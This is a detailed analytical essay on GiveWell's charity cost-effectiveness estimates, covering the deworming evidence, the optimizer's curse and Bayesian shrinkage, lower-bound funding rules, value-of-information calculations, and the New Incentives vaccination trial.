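Defenders reply that a school-wide average hides the gain to the children who had worms. In *Should the WHO withdraw support for mass deworming?*, they divide each trial's effect by the share of children infected and estimate a gain of 0.3 kg per infected child. For comparison, a three-year-old boy of median weight gains only 0.2 kg more in a year than one at the 25th percentile.

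It is harder to explain how a gain of this size could raise incomes by 10% two decades later. SoGive, a British charity analyst, calls the mechanism a "black box" in its review *Economic losers*. It also suspects that some of the income gain came at other people's expense, perhaps because dewormed people took jobs that others would have had. Mainly for that reason, it rated deworming charities at 6x to 10x, when GiveWell rated them at 12x to 19x.

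Other long-run studies give the Kenyan result some support. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* cites a study of children who were infants in the Kenyan villages during the trial and so gained only from lower transmission. Ten years later, their test scores were higher by the equivalent of 0.5 to 0.8 years of schooling. In a separate randomised programme in Uganda, children with more years of treatment did better in reading and arithmetic seven to eight years later. Neither study measured income. A campaign in the American South in the early twentieth century seems to have raised adult incomes, but a reanalysis disputes that.

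### The optimizer's curse

A donor who picks the programme with the highest estimate should expect it to do less good than estimated. Suppose ten programmes each do exactly 5 units of good per dollar, and an evaluator estimates each one with an error whose standard deviation is 5. The estimates are unbiased, each as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the ten will average about 12.7, and the donor who funds that programme will get 5. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse.

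The curse favours programmes with weak evidence. If a funder supports every programme with an estimate above 10, a programme really worth 5 has a 2% chance of being funded when the standard error of its estimate is 2.5, and a 31% chance when the standard error is 10.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the evaluator believed about such programmes before seeing the estimate. If both the prior and the error follow a bell curve, the formula is:

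adjusted estimate = m + k × (estimate − m), where k = s² / (s² + e²)

m is the mean of the prior, s is its standard deviation and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The fraction k is the weight to give the new evidence. It is near 1 for a precise estimate, which changes little, and falls toward 0 as the error grows, so that a noisy estimate shrinks most of the way back to m.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. Programme A has an estimate of 20 with an error of 10, so k is 25/125, or 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 8. Programme B has an estimate of 12 with an error of 2.5, so k is 25/31.25, or 0.8, and the adjusted estimate is 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 10.6. A donor who ranked the programmes by their raw estimates would fund A, but B is the better choice.

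A risk-neutral donor should still choose the option with the highest expected value, but the expected values here are 8 and 10.6. The figures of 20 and 12 are measurements, which a donor has to correct for what else is known before using them as expected values.

### Where the 13% comes from

GiveWell multiplies the Kenyan income effect by 13% to correct for weak evidence. Its usual corrections are much milder. It takes the trials of seasonal malaria drugs more or less at face value, and it multiplies the effect of vitamin A supplements on child deaths by 74%.

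*GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, by Cohen, starts from a prior that the Kenyan programme would raise income by about 1%. The trial's result of roughly 10% moves that only to about 1.4%, which is 13% of the reported effect. GiveWell is this sceptical because nobody has replicated the result and because the trial's effects on schooling and other intermediate outcomes were too modest to explain it. A GiveWell working document, *Deworming replicability adjustment*, tries to use deworming's effects on nutrition, cognition and schooling to predict the income gain. At the ten-year survey, for example, treated pupils had 0.3 more years of schooling. If a year of schooling raises earnings by 10%, that accounts for about 3% more income, and the schooling result needs a discount too because it comes from the same trial.

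A prior of 1%, an estimate of 10.9% and a result of 1.4% imply a k of about 0.04 in the formula. This only approximates GiveWell's reasoning, which combines several methods, some of them informal. Still, it shows that the trial contributes little, because about 1 point of the 1.4% comes from the prior. If the trial had found no effect, the formula would give 0.96%, and deworming would keep about two-thirds of its estimated value. If the prior were 2%, the result would be 2.4%.

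One early result shrank when researchers collected more data. At the 15-year survey, they asked only one-sixth of the sample detailed questions about consumption and found an effect of 0.30 in log consumption. At the 20-year survey, they asked everyone and found 0.09. Cohen says the first figure was unexpectedly large and the second was closer to what GiveWell had expected.

The drop could also mean that the benefit fades. Researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued this in 2022, because the effect on earnings fell from 0.234 at ten years to 0.039 at twenty. GiveWell had assumed a constant effect over 40 years of work. It now gives equal weight to the possibility that the effect is constant but measured noisily and the possibility that it declines, and takes 10% off its estimate as a result. For the second possibility, Cohen adjusted each survey separately. The multipliers were 7% for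 an effect of 0.234, 8% for 0.185 and 19% for 0.066, so the three adjusted effects were all between 1.3% and 1.6%. The 13% multiplier therefore depends on the size of the effect the trial found, and GiveWell would presumably have used a smaller one if the trial had found a 30% gain.

A further discount accounts for most places having far fewer worms than Busia had in 1998. GiveWell (2017) described this discount as roughly a factor of ten, on top of another factor of ten for general caution (today's 13%). Together, the two discounts cut the income gain to about 0.14%. The control group consumed $2,156 per person a year in dollars adjusted for local prices, so the gain is about $3 a year. Over a 40-year working life, that can still justify drugs costing less than $1 a year.

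### Can anyone defend the prior?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should not take expected-value estimates literally even when the estimates are unbiased. A rough calculation built from several guesses has a very large error, so it should get a small k. The error also tends to grow with the estimate. If each estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself, the prior from the example above shrinks an estimate of 10 to 6.0 and an estimate of 100 to 5.2. Beyond a certain point, then, a higher estimate is a weaker reason to give. Karnofsky thought that people could rarely make this adjustment well with an explicit formula, because intuition draws on far more experience than anyone can write down. He also thought that most formal attempts reduce estimates too little.

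Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) is an essay by Chris Smith, who had been the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses. He grants that the optimizer's curse is real and serious, but thinks the remedy works only for an organisation with a long record of both its predictions and the measured results. Charity evaluators have no such record, so they treat their intuitions as probability distributions. Smith thinks ignorance is not a probability distribution. He also finds Karnofsky's position odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula, and someone who can't may not have one.

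One reply is that declining to state a prior doesn't avoid the problem, because ranking programmes by their raw estimates gives the same order as the formula with an infinitely wide prior. Such a prior treats a multiple of 1,000x as no more surprising than one of 10x. Smith quotes Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arguing that a person must eventually turn all uncertainty into a probability to act. Smith answers that people can act without probabilistic decision theory, by favouring programmes that look good under several different models, as mosquito nets do, or by learning more before deciding.

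GiveWell replies that some priors are easier to defend than others. Its researchers have a rough sense of how much a childhood health programme could raise adult income, but little sense of what multiple a deworming charity should have, so they apply their scepticism to the income effect and leave the final multiple alone. This answers part of Smith's objection. But for deworming, the result is almost proportional to the prior, and another careful evaluator could start from 0.5% or 2% instead of 1%. The 1.4% result is therefore much less secure than its precision suggests, though that is no reason to go back to 10.9%.

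### Funding by a lower bound

Noah Haber shared first prize in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its cost-effectiveness analyses. His essay, *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, proposed a rule that does not need a prior. An evaluator would run a Monte Carlo simulation on the important inputs and rank programmes by a low point in the range of results, such as the 20th percentile, instead of by the best guess. A programme with weak evidence has a wide range of results, so its 20th percentile is low. In its first response, GiveWell agreed that it might be giving too much money to uncertain programmes and described its deworming discount as an ad hoc adjustment.

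A year later, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) rejected the rule. Haber's argument assumes that the inputs are raw data. GiveWell says that most of its inputs are already adjusted beliefs, so using a lower bound would penalise uncertain programmes such as deworming twice.

The table applies the 20th percentile to A and B from the earlier example and to a third programme, C, before and after shrinkage.

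| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate, with its error | 20 ± 10 | 12 ± 2.5 | 35 ± 10 |
| 20th percentile of the raw estimate | 11.6 | 9.9 | 26.6 |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 8.0 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| 20th percentile after shrinkage | 4.2 | 8.7 | 7.2 |

The rule corrects too little when applied to the raw estimates, because it still ranks A above B. When applied after shrinkage, it corrects too much and ranks B above C, although C does more good on average. A fixed percentile ranks the options correctly only by luck, because it does not account for how plausible the claim was to begin with.

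GiveWell's answer depends on its inputs having been adjusted, and it admits that some were not. For mosquito nets, it had taken a separate average for each country of noisy tests of whether mosquitoes survive insecticide, and then cut its estimate of the nets' effect by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It had also assumed that rotavirus causes 2% of deaths from diarrhoea among young children in the Indian state of Bihar, against 36% in Nigeria's Bauchi state, although a trial in India found that the vaccine halves severe cases. Dividing data into small pieces like this produces extreme values by chance, which lets the curse operate. GiveWell said it would correct such inputs one at a time.

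The rules give very different results for deworming. For each rule, the table shows the income effect a donor would count and the new rating of a programme that GiveWell rates at 10x, assuming almost all the programme's value comes from income.

| Rule | Income effect counted | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Take GiveWell's pooled figure from the trial at face value | 10.9% | 77x |
| 20th percentile of the trial's consumption result | 7.9% | 56x |
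| 20th percentile of the trial's earnings result | 1.3% | 9x |
| GiveWell's adjusted figure | 1.4% | 10x |
| 20th percentile of GiveWell's figure, if its standard deviation is 1 point | 0.6% | 4x |

If an evaluator uses the lower bound from the raw data, deworming is either the best programme on GiveWell's list or an ordinary one, depending on which result they choose. GiveWell would stop funding deworming if it used a lower bound on the adjusted figure.

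### Would the ranking change?

Tanae Rao, who had helped Sam Nolan rebuild GiveWell's models, went further than GiveWell or Haber. In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, Rao shrank the rebuilt models' estimates for GiveWell's top charities towards a prior with a mean of 0.01 units per dollar, about 3x, and a standard deviation of half the mean. New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents to have their children vaccinated, fell from second place to fourth. It fell to third when Rao used only a quarter of the measured uncertainty, and with an eighth the order did not change.

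Rao concluded that an evaluator who quantifies only some inputs may get the ranking wrong. Evaluators tend to include confidence intervals for trial results, which are easy to find, and leave out doubts that are harder to quantify, such as whether a trial's setting resembles the programme's. This penalises a charity whose trials were small but closely matched its work, and favours one whose trials were large but took place in very different settings. Most of the uncertainty about deworming is of the kind that evaluators tend to leave out.

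Rao called the exercise rough and no longer endorses all of the post. GiveWell's objection to a double penalty also applies here, because Rao started from a model that already included GiveWell's discounts. For a deworming programme estimated at 10x with an error of 7x, the same prior would give about 3.3x, roughly the value of cash.

The curse does not always change a ranking. If every estimate has the same error, they all have the same k, so shrinking them towards the prior keeps their order. The order can also stay the same when the errors are unequal, if the programmes' true values differ greatly. If the prior in the example had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5, A would shrink to 17 and B to 11.9, so A would still rank first. Many people who work on global health think that a few programmes are far better than the rest, which supports a wide prior. Nobody has measured whether the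 true differences between GiveWell's programmes are larger than the errors in its estimates.

Even when the ranking is right, the size of the estimates matters to a funder that uses a threshold. If GiveWell overestimates every programme's cost-effectiveness by half, it will rank them correctly but still fund programmes at 4x, believing they reach 6x.

GiveWell agreed that it should show how uncertain its estimates are. In 2023 it promised ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile for important inputs and, in some cases, for final multiples. Its draft for mosquito nets in Uganda gave a best guess of 18x and a range from 7x to 27x. By mid-2024 its published models still didn't include ranges for final multiples. When a reader asked why, Alex Cohen, who wrote the deworming analysis, replied that GiveWell should have added them. He said the full simulations had run into problems and GiveWell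 had given priority to updated reports. He also repeated that the ranges would not decide grants. GiveWell's November 2024 review of cash transfers included such a range.

### Where deworming stands in GiveWell's grants

In August 2022 GiveWell took four deworming programmes off its list of top charities, along with GiveDirectly. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* attributes the decision to too much uncertainty about the results. Evidence Action, which runs the largest of the four, Deworm the World, published GiveWell's statement that its opinion of deworming's cost-effectiveness had not changed. GiveWell could still make deworming grants from a separate fund for programmes outside the list. So although GiveWell refuses to penalise uncertainty when it makes grants, it does something similar when it chooses which charities to recommend to the public.

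The grants have shrunk since then, mainly because there are fewer worms. In *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024), a report on a renewal grant, GiveWell judged deworming likely to be cost-effective in Nigeria and Pakistan, where there had been little treatment before. It was unsure about Kenya and India, where infections had fallen, and said that its model did not estimate the benefits accurately everywhere. In April 2025 GiveWell gave Deworm the World another $1.4 million. It intends to continue its support until 2027 so that the charity can leave Kenya responsibly, and it mainly worries that infections will rebound afterwards. It is also phasing out its support in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province of Pakistan, because it expects too little return on its staff's time. In *Lookback* (2025), a review of its earlier grants in India, GiveWell estimates that they achieved about 10x and says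 it would make them again, though with important caveats about its confidence.

### What more research could settle

A further round of the Kenyan survey is under way. The AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists record their plans before analysing data, has a plan for the round's second set of interviews. GiveWell expects detailed figures on consumption, which could help show whether the gains fade. Settling that question completely would raise or lower GiveWell's estimate by about a tenth, so a programme at 10x would move to 11x or 9x.

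The new round can't show whether the original result was luck. It follows the same pupils from the same 75 schools, so if the treated schools happened to have more promising pupils in 1998, that advantage will still be there. Finding out would take a different trial, and the Kenyan one shows how slow that would be. Ten years after treatment, many participants were still in school, and the researchers had no good figures on consumption until the fifteenth year. A trial that began in 2027 wouldn't produce useful income data until the early 2040s. GiveWell also said in 2017 that such research would be slow, but thought it would cost only a small fraction of the tens of millions of dollars that governments and charities spend on deworming each year.

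Whether a second trial would change any grants depends on the shape of the prior as well as its mean. Suppose two donors both expect an income effect of about 1.4%, and a new trial with a standard error of 5 points again finds 10.9%. The first donor, who has a bell-curve prior like the one in the formula, raises the estimate to about 1.8%. The second, who thought there was a 95% chance that the effect was 1% and a 5% chance that it was 10%, raises it to about 3.4%. In a place where deworming scores 5x today, just under GiveWell's threshold of 6x, the first donor would rate it at 6.3x after the trial and the second at about 12x. Because GiveWell's method is informal, it is unclear which donor GiveWell resembles more.

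Croke and Atun (2019), in *The long run impact of early childhood deworming on numeracy and literacy*, studied a Ugandan trial that treated preschool children between 2000 and 2003. Those children are now in their twenties and early thirties, so a survey of their incomes might provide a second estimate without a 15-year wait.

The same survey could ask about their children, and the answer might matter more. Each participant in the Kenyan study had about 1.8 children old enough to count. Taken at face value, its finding on child deaths implies that treating 1,000 pupils would avert about 31 deaths for less than $2,500 in drugs. That is under $80 per death averted, compared with $3,000 to $5,500 for GiveWell's top charities. A donor should shrink the claimed effect heavily. But even after a tenfold cut for lighter infections and the 13% multiplier that GiveWell applies only to income, the cost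 would be about $6,000 per death averted, and any gain in income would be an additional benefit. Delivery costs would raise this figure, and the deaths averted would come a decade or more after the treatment. If the Ugandan families showed a similar fall in child deaths, deworming could clear the threshold in places where it now falls short. The Kenyan estimate took about 10,000 births to reach a standard error of 7 deaths per 1,000, so a Ugandan survey would have to be about as large.

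## GiveWell's top charities: how much to spend on checking them

The deworming estimate is shaky because it rests on one trial. Insecticide-treated mosquito nets have much better evidence, yet GiveWell's estimate for them also has a wide range. In December 2023 GiveWell published a simplified model of a net campaign in Uganda by the Against Malaria Foundation, one of its top charities. The table shows the seven inputs that most affect the model's estimate of 18x and the range around it. The last column shows how the estimate changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their best guesses.

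| Input | Best guess | 25th to 75th percentile | Multiple across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children under five who die of malaria each year | 0.6% | 0.3% to 0.9% | 9x to 27x |
| Benefit lost because other funders would have paid | 33% | 14% to 58% | 23x to 11x |
| Cost per child under five reached | $22 | $18 to $30 | 22x to 13x |
| Years of effective protection | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 14x to 21x |
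| Higher incomes later in life, relative to child deaths averted | 71% | 37% to 102% | 15x to 21x |
| Fall in malaria deaths from the campaign | 51% | 45% to 58% | 16x to 20x |
| Other benefits and drawbacks | 38% | 26% to 51% | 16x to 20x |
| All inputs together | 18x | | 7x to 27x |

The campaign would come out at about 2x if every input were at the bad end of its range, and at almost 80x if every input were at the good end. GiveWell's overall range is much narrower because it comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which good values for some inputs usually offset bad values for others.

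The death rate alone moves the estimate across nearly the whole range, because it comes from statistical models that give different results. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (GiveWell, 2024) compares the source GiveWell normally used, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), with a United Nations group. The UN figure for young children's malaria deaths was about 2.5 times as high as IHME's in Chad and 45% as high in Uganda. A cut to 45% would lower the estimate for the Ugandan campaign from 18x to about 8x.

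### The most that perfect knowledge could be worth

Nolan and colleagues calculated the value of removing all such doubts about the five charities they modelled. These were the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly, New Incentives, Malaria Consortium (which gives children preventive malaria drugs) and Helen Keller International (which gives children vitamin A). The work took about 300 hours and earned an honourable mention in GiveWell's 2022 contest.

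They started from GiveWell's spreadsheets and gave each input a distribution whose average was GiveWell's best guess. Proportions got a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, and most other inputs got a lognormal one, which cannot fall below zero and has a long upper tail. They then drew every input at random many times, took the best charity's result from each draw, and averaged those results to find what a donor who knew the true values would achieve.

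Without that knowledge, the donor would give everything to Helen Keller, which had the highest mean cost-effectiveness. Knowing each charity's true cost-effectiveness would add 0.0077 units per dollar, or 11.3% of what the informed donor achieves, so the donor could spend up to that share of the budget on research. These figures imply about 0.061 units per dollar without the knowledge and 0.069 with it, or roughly 18x and 20x on GiveWell's scale.

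Real research leaves some doubt, so Nolan and colleagues suggest spending about a tenth of the limit, or 1.1% of the budget, a rule they take from Douglas Hubbard, a consultant on measurement and decisions. GiveWell made about $340 million of grants in total in 2024. A limit of 11.3% of that would be $38 million, and a tenth of the limit would be $3.8 million. The rule is only a rough guide. In the earlier example of options A and B, one imperfect trial was worth almost half as much as perfect information and another was worth nothing.

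### A charity that GiveWell had not recommended

Hannah Rokebrand, one of the three, also spent three days on a rough model of the Catherine Hamlin Fistula Foundation, which repairs injuries from childbirth and works to prevent them. The mean estimate was 0.057 units per dollar, about 17x and just behind Helen Keller. To value research on the fistula charity, Nolan and colleagues held the alternative fixed at Helen Keller's mean and let only the fistula charity's estimate vary. Perfect information about the fistula charity was worth up to 17% of the budget, more than perfect information about all five recommended charities together.

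The limit is high because the two means are almost level and the range for the fistula charity is wide, so there is a good chance that learning the true values would change the donor's choice. But part of that width reflects how little time anyone had spent on the model, and a few more days of reading might remove some of it cheaply. Nolan and colleagues also did not shrink the estimate towards a prior. When a new charity reaches 17x in a three-day model, the estimate is probably too high because of the optimizer's curse. If the charity's true mean were nearer 8x, far fewer draws would put it ahead of Helen Keller, and research on it would be worth much less.

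They then looked for the single input most worth studying. For each input, they held all the others at their averages, drew values for that one, and let the donor pick the fistula charity or Helen Keller, whichever was better at that value. The average gain over the draws is the value of learning that input. This is a shortcut, because the full calculation would require rerunning the whole model thousands of times for each input. The two inputs most worth studying were how many midwives the charity trains each year and how much of their careers those midwives spend working elsewhere. The charity could probably find the first number in its own records.

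This method ranks inputs differently from a table like the one for Uganda. The cost of reaching a child moves the Ugandan estimate from 22x to 13x, but a funder with a threshold of 10x would pay for the campaign at either figure. Within these ranges, the death rate is the only one of the seven inputs that can bring the estimate below 10x by itself, so it is the one to study first. The case for studying it is weaker at a threshold of 8x.

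### What the 11.3% leaves out

The simulation covers only the quantities in the models. GiveWell says its own ranges have the same limit, so they cannot show that a model has the wrong structure or omits a benefit. The Ugandan table, for example, has no line for children who would have slept under a net without the campaign. GiveWell assumed at the time that few people would get nets any other way.

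Nolan and colleagues used one global average for each charity, although GiveWell decides country by country. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, its account of a $96 million grant for nets in four African countries, gives estimates from 9x to 19x, depending on the place. The simulation also didn't limit how much money each charity could use. Nolan and colleagues think that adding countries and their funding gaps would probably raise the value of information. Having more places to choose from would raise it, but limiting how much each can use would lower it, because a donor with enough money to fill every gap has no choice left for research to improve.

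Another flaw probably makes the 11.3% too high. GiveWell values a child's life equally whichever charity saves it, but Nolan and colleagues built a separate model for each charity and drew that value separately in each. In some draws, a child saved by vitamin A therefore counts for more than a child saved by a net, and Helen Keller comes out ahead for a reason that no research could discover. They suggest adjusting the estimate downwards for this, without saying by how much. They also admit to "an aesthetic bias": when a model gave a sizeable chance of harm or an extremely long tail, they assumed a mistake and altered it. Some of those tails may have been real, and information is most valuable when tails are long, so these changes may have made the estimate too low.

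### What GiveWell found when it checked

GiveWell ran its own check from August to November 2023. About five researchers, most of them new to the programmes, spent two weeks on each of its four top charities looking for ways the analysis could be wrong. Five to seven colleagues with more experience helped, and outside experts sent comments. GiveWell predicted that the findings would lead it to make between $5 million and $40 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and to drop a similar amount.

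GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) estimates that the red teaming added about $37 million of grants and prevented about $20 million. Most of the change came from comparing several sources of data on deaths. GiveWell found that IHME had greatly underestimated malaria in Chad, and it put over $29 million into nets and preventive drugs there. It also decided against renewing a $20 million net campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra, where its model had used too high a death rate.

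A larger error in the models did not change any funding. GiveWell had assumed that only about 5% of people would get nets without a campaign, but surveys suggested that 23% to 29% of young children in the four countries it was considering would sleep under one anyway. Correcting this cut the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25%, but nets were still worth funding in those countries.

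If the $37 million did just 1x more good per dollar than it would have done elsewhere, the gain from the check would equal another $3.7 million of grants at 10x. That is almost exactly what the one-tenth rule would allow for research in a year. The core team spent about 40 working weeks on the check, which would cost far less than $3.7 million, though the follow-up in 2024 took much more work. GiveWell also decided not to pay for new surveys of vitamin A deficiency, because they cost too much relative to the money they could redirect in each country.

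### Choosing again every year

Nolan and colleagues considered a single decision, but GiveWell makes grants every year and can change its choices. Naguib (2023), in *The Funder's Meta-Problem*, simulated a funder choosing among ten programmes over fifteen periods. In each period the funder can pay for one programme and evaluate either that programme or a different one.

Each programme has a fixed average effect, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half the programmes do harm on average. The effect also varies at random from one period to the next, so even a good study can mislead. The funder begins with one observation of each programme, and after that it sees what a funded programme achieves only if it evaluates that programme. The score is the wellbeing of the people the programmes serve, with later periods counting slightly less. Naguib uses a risk-averse measure, which gives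 extra weight to people who are worse off.

Naguib compared never evaluating any programme with evaluating a random one, the second-ranked one, or one chosen by an algorithm that simulates many possible futures. Evaluating the second-ranked programme did about as well as using the algorithm. After four periods, both had gained over 20% more than never evaluating, and after seven, over 30% more.

Studying the runner-up works well because it is usually the programme most likely to overtake the leader. After a good result it moves into first place, and the old leader is studied next. After a bad result it drops, and the programme below it is studied next. The weakness of this rule is that an overrated leader isn't studied until something passes it, so it is important to shrink noisy estimates before ranking them. Naguib's successful funder shrank them by combining all the evidence on a programme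 with what is known about programmes in general. Another version counted an effect in full if it was significant at the 10% level and as zero otherwise, and the better approaches beat it by about 20% after five periods.

These gains are larger than any possible from the single decision, but the simulation treats evaluation as free. An increase of 20% would justify spending up to 17% of the budget on research, and an increase of 30% up to 23%. These conversions are rough because Naguib's score does not rise in proportion to money. The simulation also assumes that all programmes cost the same, that none enters or leaves the list, and that the funder can drop and restart a programme at no cost. Its evaluations produce results within a period, whereas the Kenyan deworming trial took ten years to produce its first income data. Naguib tried only one set of assumptions about how much programmes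 differ, and acknowledges that others might give different results. Even the best method scored well below a funder who always knew the best programme.

### Paying for programmes that do not exist yet

A funder can also pay for research that creates new programmes. Suppose it has a budget of m and spends c on a project with probability p of producing a programme n times as good as the best one available. If the project fails, the funder gives the rest of the money to the old programme. The project is worth funding when:

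p × (n − 1) > c / (m − c)

With $1 billion to give, a $1 million research project roughly breaks even if it has a 1% chance of improving on the best programme by 10%. This looks like an easy test to pass, and simulations also support spending heavily on research. They cover budgets from $10 million to $1 billion and assume that new programmes average between 10% and 110% of the value of the best existing one. On average across these cases, a funder with at least $100 million should spend more than half of it on research and the rest on the best programme available afterwards. This does 23% to 56% more good than spending all the money on existing programmes.

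Critics doubt the assumption about averages. Researchers have tried a great many health programmes, and only a few do more than about six times as much good as cash, so a typical new idea may be far less than half as good as the best ones. Defenders of the result reply that research can improve the best programme, which should do much better than trying a typical new idea, and that neglected fields may have more left to find. They agree that the averages should come from historical data.

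The spread of results matters at least as much as the average. Suppose a funder with $100 million pays for ten research projects at $1 million each, and new programmes average half the value of the best existing one. If the standard deviation is also half the value of the best existing programme, the best option after the research will be worth about 1.29 times the old one on average. The remaining $90 million will do as much good as $116 million would have done before. If the standard deviation is only a fifth, the ten projects will almost never find a better programme, and the funder will do about as much good as $90 million would have done without the research.

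Both figures assume that the funder knows exactly how good each new programme is. In practice it would have to rely on studies, so the optimizer's curse applies. If the errors in those studies are as large as the true differences between programmes, a funder who shrinks the estimates correctly gains only about 10% from the best option in the favourable case. The remaining $90 million then does as much good as $99 million would have done without the research, so almost all the benefit of the research is lost. A promising programme therefore needs further testing, and c should include the cost of that testing.

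### Why the figures differ

The calculations describe different problems, so their results do not contradict each other.

| Calculation | What research can change | Cost of research | Gain in good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan and colleagues | Which of five charities gets one budget | Not deducted | 13% |
| Naguib | Which of ten programmes gets funded in each of fifteen periods | None | Over 20% after four periods, over 30% after seven |
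| Simulations of new programmes | Which programmes exist | Deducted | 23% to 56% |

Nolan and colleagues studied charities that GiveWell had already selected from a much larger field. Four of the five were similarly cost-effective and far better than cash, so picking the wrong one of the four would lose little value. Naguib's funder starts with unscreened programmes, many of them harmful, and has only one observation of each, so its first choice is often bad. Without research, it would repeat that choice for all fifteen periods. In the simulations of new programmes, the funder keeps the best of dozens of attempts and ignores the rest, so failures matter little and rare successes are very valuable.

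For a funder that is only reviewing well-studied charities, the lower figure is the better guide, though it is the weakest in one respect because it covers a single budget. Brown, who works at GiveWell, reports in *How does research affect philanthropy?* that GiveWell directs 10% to 20% of its funding to research and evaluation, including about $10 million a year for new trials. Brown gives the example of a $2 million trial with a 30% chance of showing that a programme is worth 11x, when grants would otherwise go to something at 10x. If $10 million a year then moves to the better programme for ten years, the expected gain is worth $3 million of grants at 10x, before any discount for delay. If the result guided only one year's grants, the gain would be worth $300,000, far less than the trial's cost.

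## Vaccination incentives and seasonal migration: trials that redirected grants

Brown's $2 million trial illustrates a calculation that GiveWell makes before it pays for research. The calculation gives a study its own cost-effectiveness multiple, so that GiveWell can compare the study with the programmes the same money would fund. *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) presents this calculation as one input to GiveWell's decisions about studies.

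### The calculation, line by line

Brown sets out the example as follows.

| Line | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of the study | $2 million |
| Money that moves to the programme each year after a favourable result | $10 million |
| Years for which it moves | 10 |
| Chance of a favourable result | 30% |
| Programme's multiple after a favourable result | 11x |
| Multiple of whatever the money would fund otherwise | 10x |
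| Gain per year after a favourable result | about 34,000 units |
| Expected gain per year, allowing for the 30% chance | about 10,000 units |
| Expected gain over ten years, discounted | about 82,000 units |
| Study's own multiple | 12x |

Moving a dollar from 10x to 11x gains one benchmark's worth of good, which was 0.003355 units when Brown did the sum. For $10 million that is about 34,000 units. Ten years of the expected gain would come to about 100,000 units, and a discount of roughly 4% a year reduces this to 82,000. Spread over the study's $2 million cost, that is 0.041 units per dollar, or 12 times the benchmark. The benchmark cancels out, so the whole calculation fits on one line:

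study's multiple = chance × gain in multiple × discounted money moved / cost = 0.30 × 1 × $81 million / $2 million ≈ 12

A study at 12x is a better purchase than a programme at 10x. But if the chance of a favourable result is 20% instead of 30%, the study is worth only 8x, and the $2 million would do more good in the programme. The two are equal at a chance of about 25%. The decision therefore depends on whether the chance is above or below 25%, which few people could judge with confidence. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same.

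| Change | Study's multiple |
|---|---|
| None | 12x |
| Chance of a favourable result is 20% | 8x |
| Favourable result puts the programme at 10.5x | 6x |
| Favourable result puts the programme at 12x | 24x |
| Money moves for five years instead of ten | 7x |
| Gains start three years later, because the study takes that long | 11x |

The gap between 11x and 10x is the least certain input, because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. GiveWell's range for one mosquito net campaign in Uganda was 7x to 27x, and no trial could distinguish an 11x programme from a 10x one. The 11x makes sense only as an average over the favourable results GiveWell might see, some much higher than 11x.

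The example also leaves out the value of bad news about a programme that already receives money. GiveWell has paid for some trials that brought good news and others that brought bad news.

### Paying parents to vaccinate their children

New Incentives gives cash to parents in northern Nigeria who bring their infants to government clinics for free routine vaccines. During the trial, a family could receive 500 naira for each of the first four visits and 2,000 for the measles vaccine at nine months, for a total of 4,000 naira, or about $11.

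GiveWell paid about $4 million for the trial, which the research organisation IDinsight ran from 2017 to 2020. Of the 167 clinics in the trial, 84 offered the payments and 83 served as controls. IDinsight chose clinics at least 17 kilometres apart so that few parents from control areas would travel to a clinic that paid. At the end, it surveyed the families of 5,173 children aged 12 to 16 months.

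IDinsight's *Impact of Conditional Cash Transfers on Routine Childhood Immunizations* reports that the payments raised the share of children vaccinated against tuberculosis by 16 percentage points and against measles by 14 points. The share with at least one dose of the five-in-one vaccine rose by 21 points, and the share who had received the full course rose by 27 points (95% confidence interval 23 to 32).

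Brown describes the last result, a rise of 27 points, as 1.7 times GiveWell's earlier best guess of 16 points, which followed a review of similar programmes. But the three outcomes that the researchers had named in advance as the main ones rose by 17 points on average, almost exactly as predicted, so how surprising the trial was depends on which outcome one compares with the prediction.

GiveWell's *New Incentives (Conditional Cash Transfers to Increase Infant Vaccination)* (2020) explains how GiveWell turned the 17 points into an estimate of 22. It raised the figure by about a fifth because some parents, more often in the control group, probably reported vaccinations that had not happened. The tuberculosis vaccine usually leaves a scar, and only 41% of control children had a visible one, although 63% of control parents reported the vaccination. GiveWell added another 11% because some vaccines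 need several doses and the trial's main measure counted any dose. It then gave the trial 80% of the weight and its own prediction 20%, which lowered the estimate by 4%. GiveWell adjusted the deworming trial's result much more harshly, multiplying its income effect by 13%. The vaccination trial tested the same programme in the same three states where the money would go, and earlier studies of similar payments had found similar effects.

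Both upward adjustments rest on judgement. Without them, the programme's rating of 11x in 2020 would have been nearer 8x or 9x. GiveWell acknowledged that it might have an incentive to read the results favourably, since it had recommended funding the trial. It also could not explain why the vaccination rates parents reported in the control areas rose from about 15% to 25% in 2017 to about 60% at the end of the trial, while clinic records there showed no increase.

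A year before the results arrived, GiveWell had to decide whether to pay up to $2.1 million to finish the trial. In GiveWell's *IDinsight — Endline Evaluation of New Incentives RCT* (2020), the programme scores about 5x, an average of 4x from an old model and 8x from a new one, weighted towards the old. Finishing the trial scores about 10x. The trial could score higher because GiveWell would spend large sums on the programme only if the results were good. GiveWell assumed that New Incentives could then use $20 million a year, close to the grants for 2020 to 2026, which came to a little over $17 million a year.

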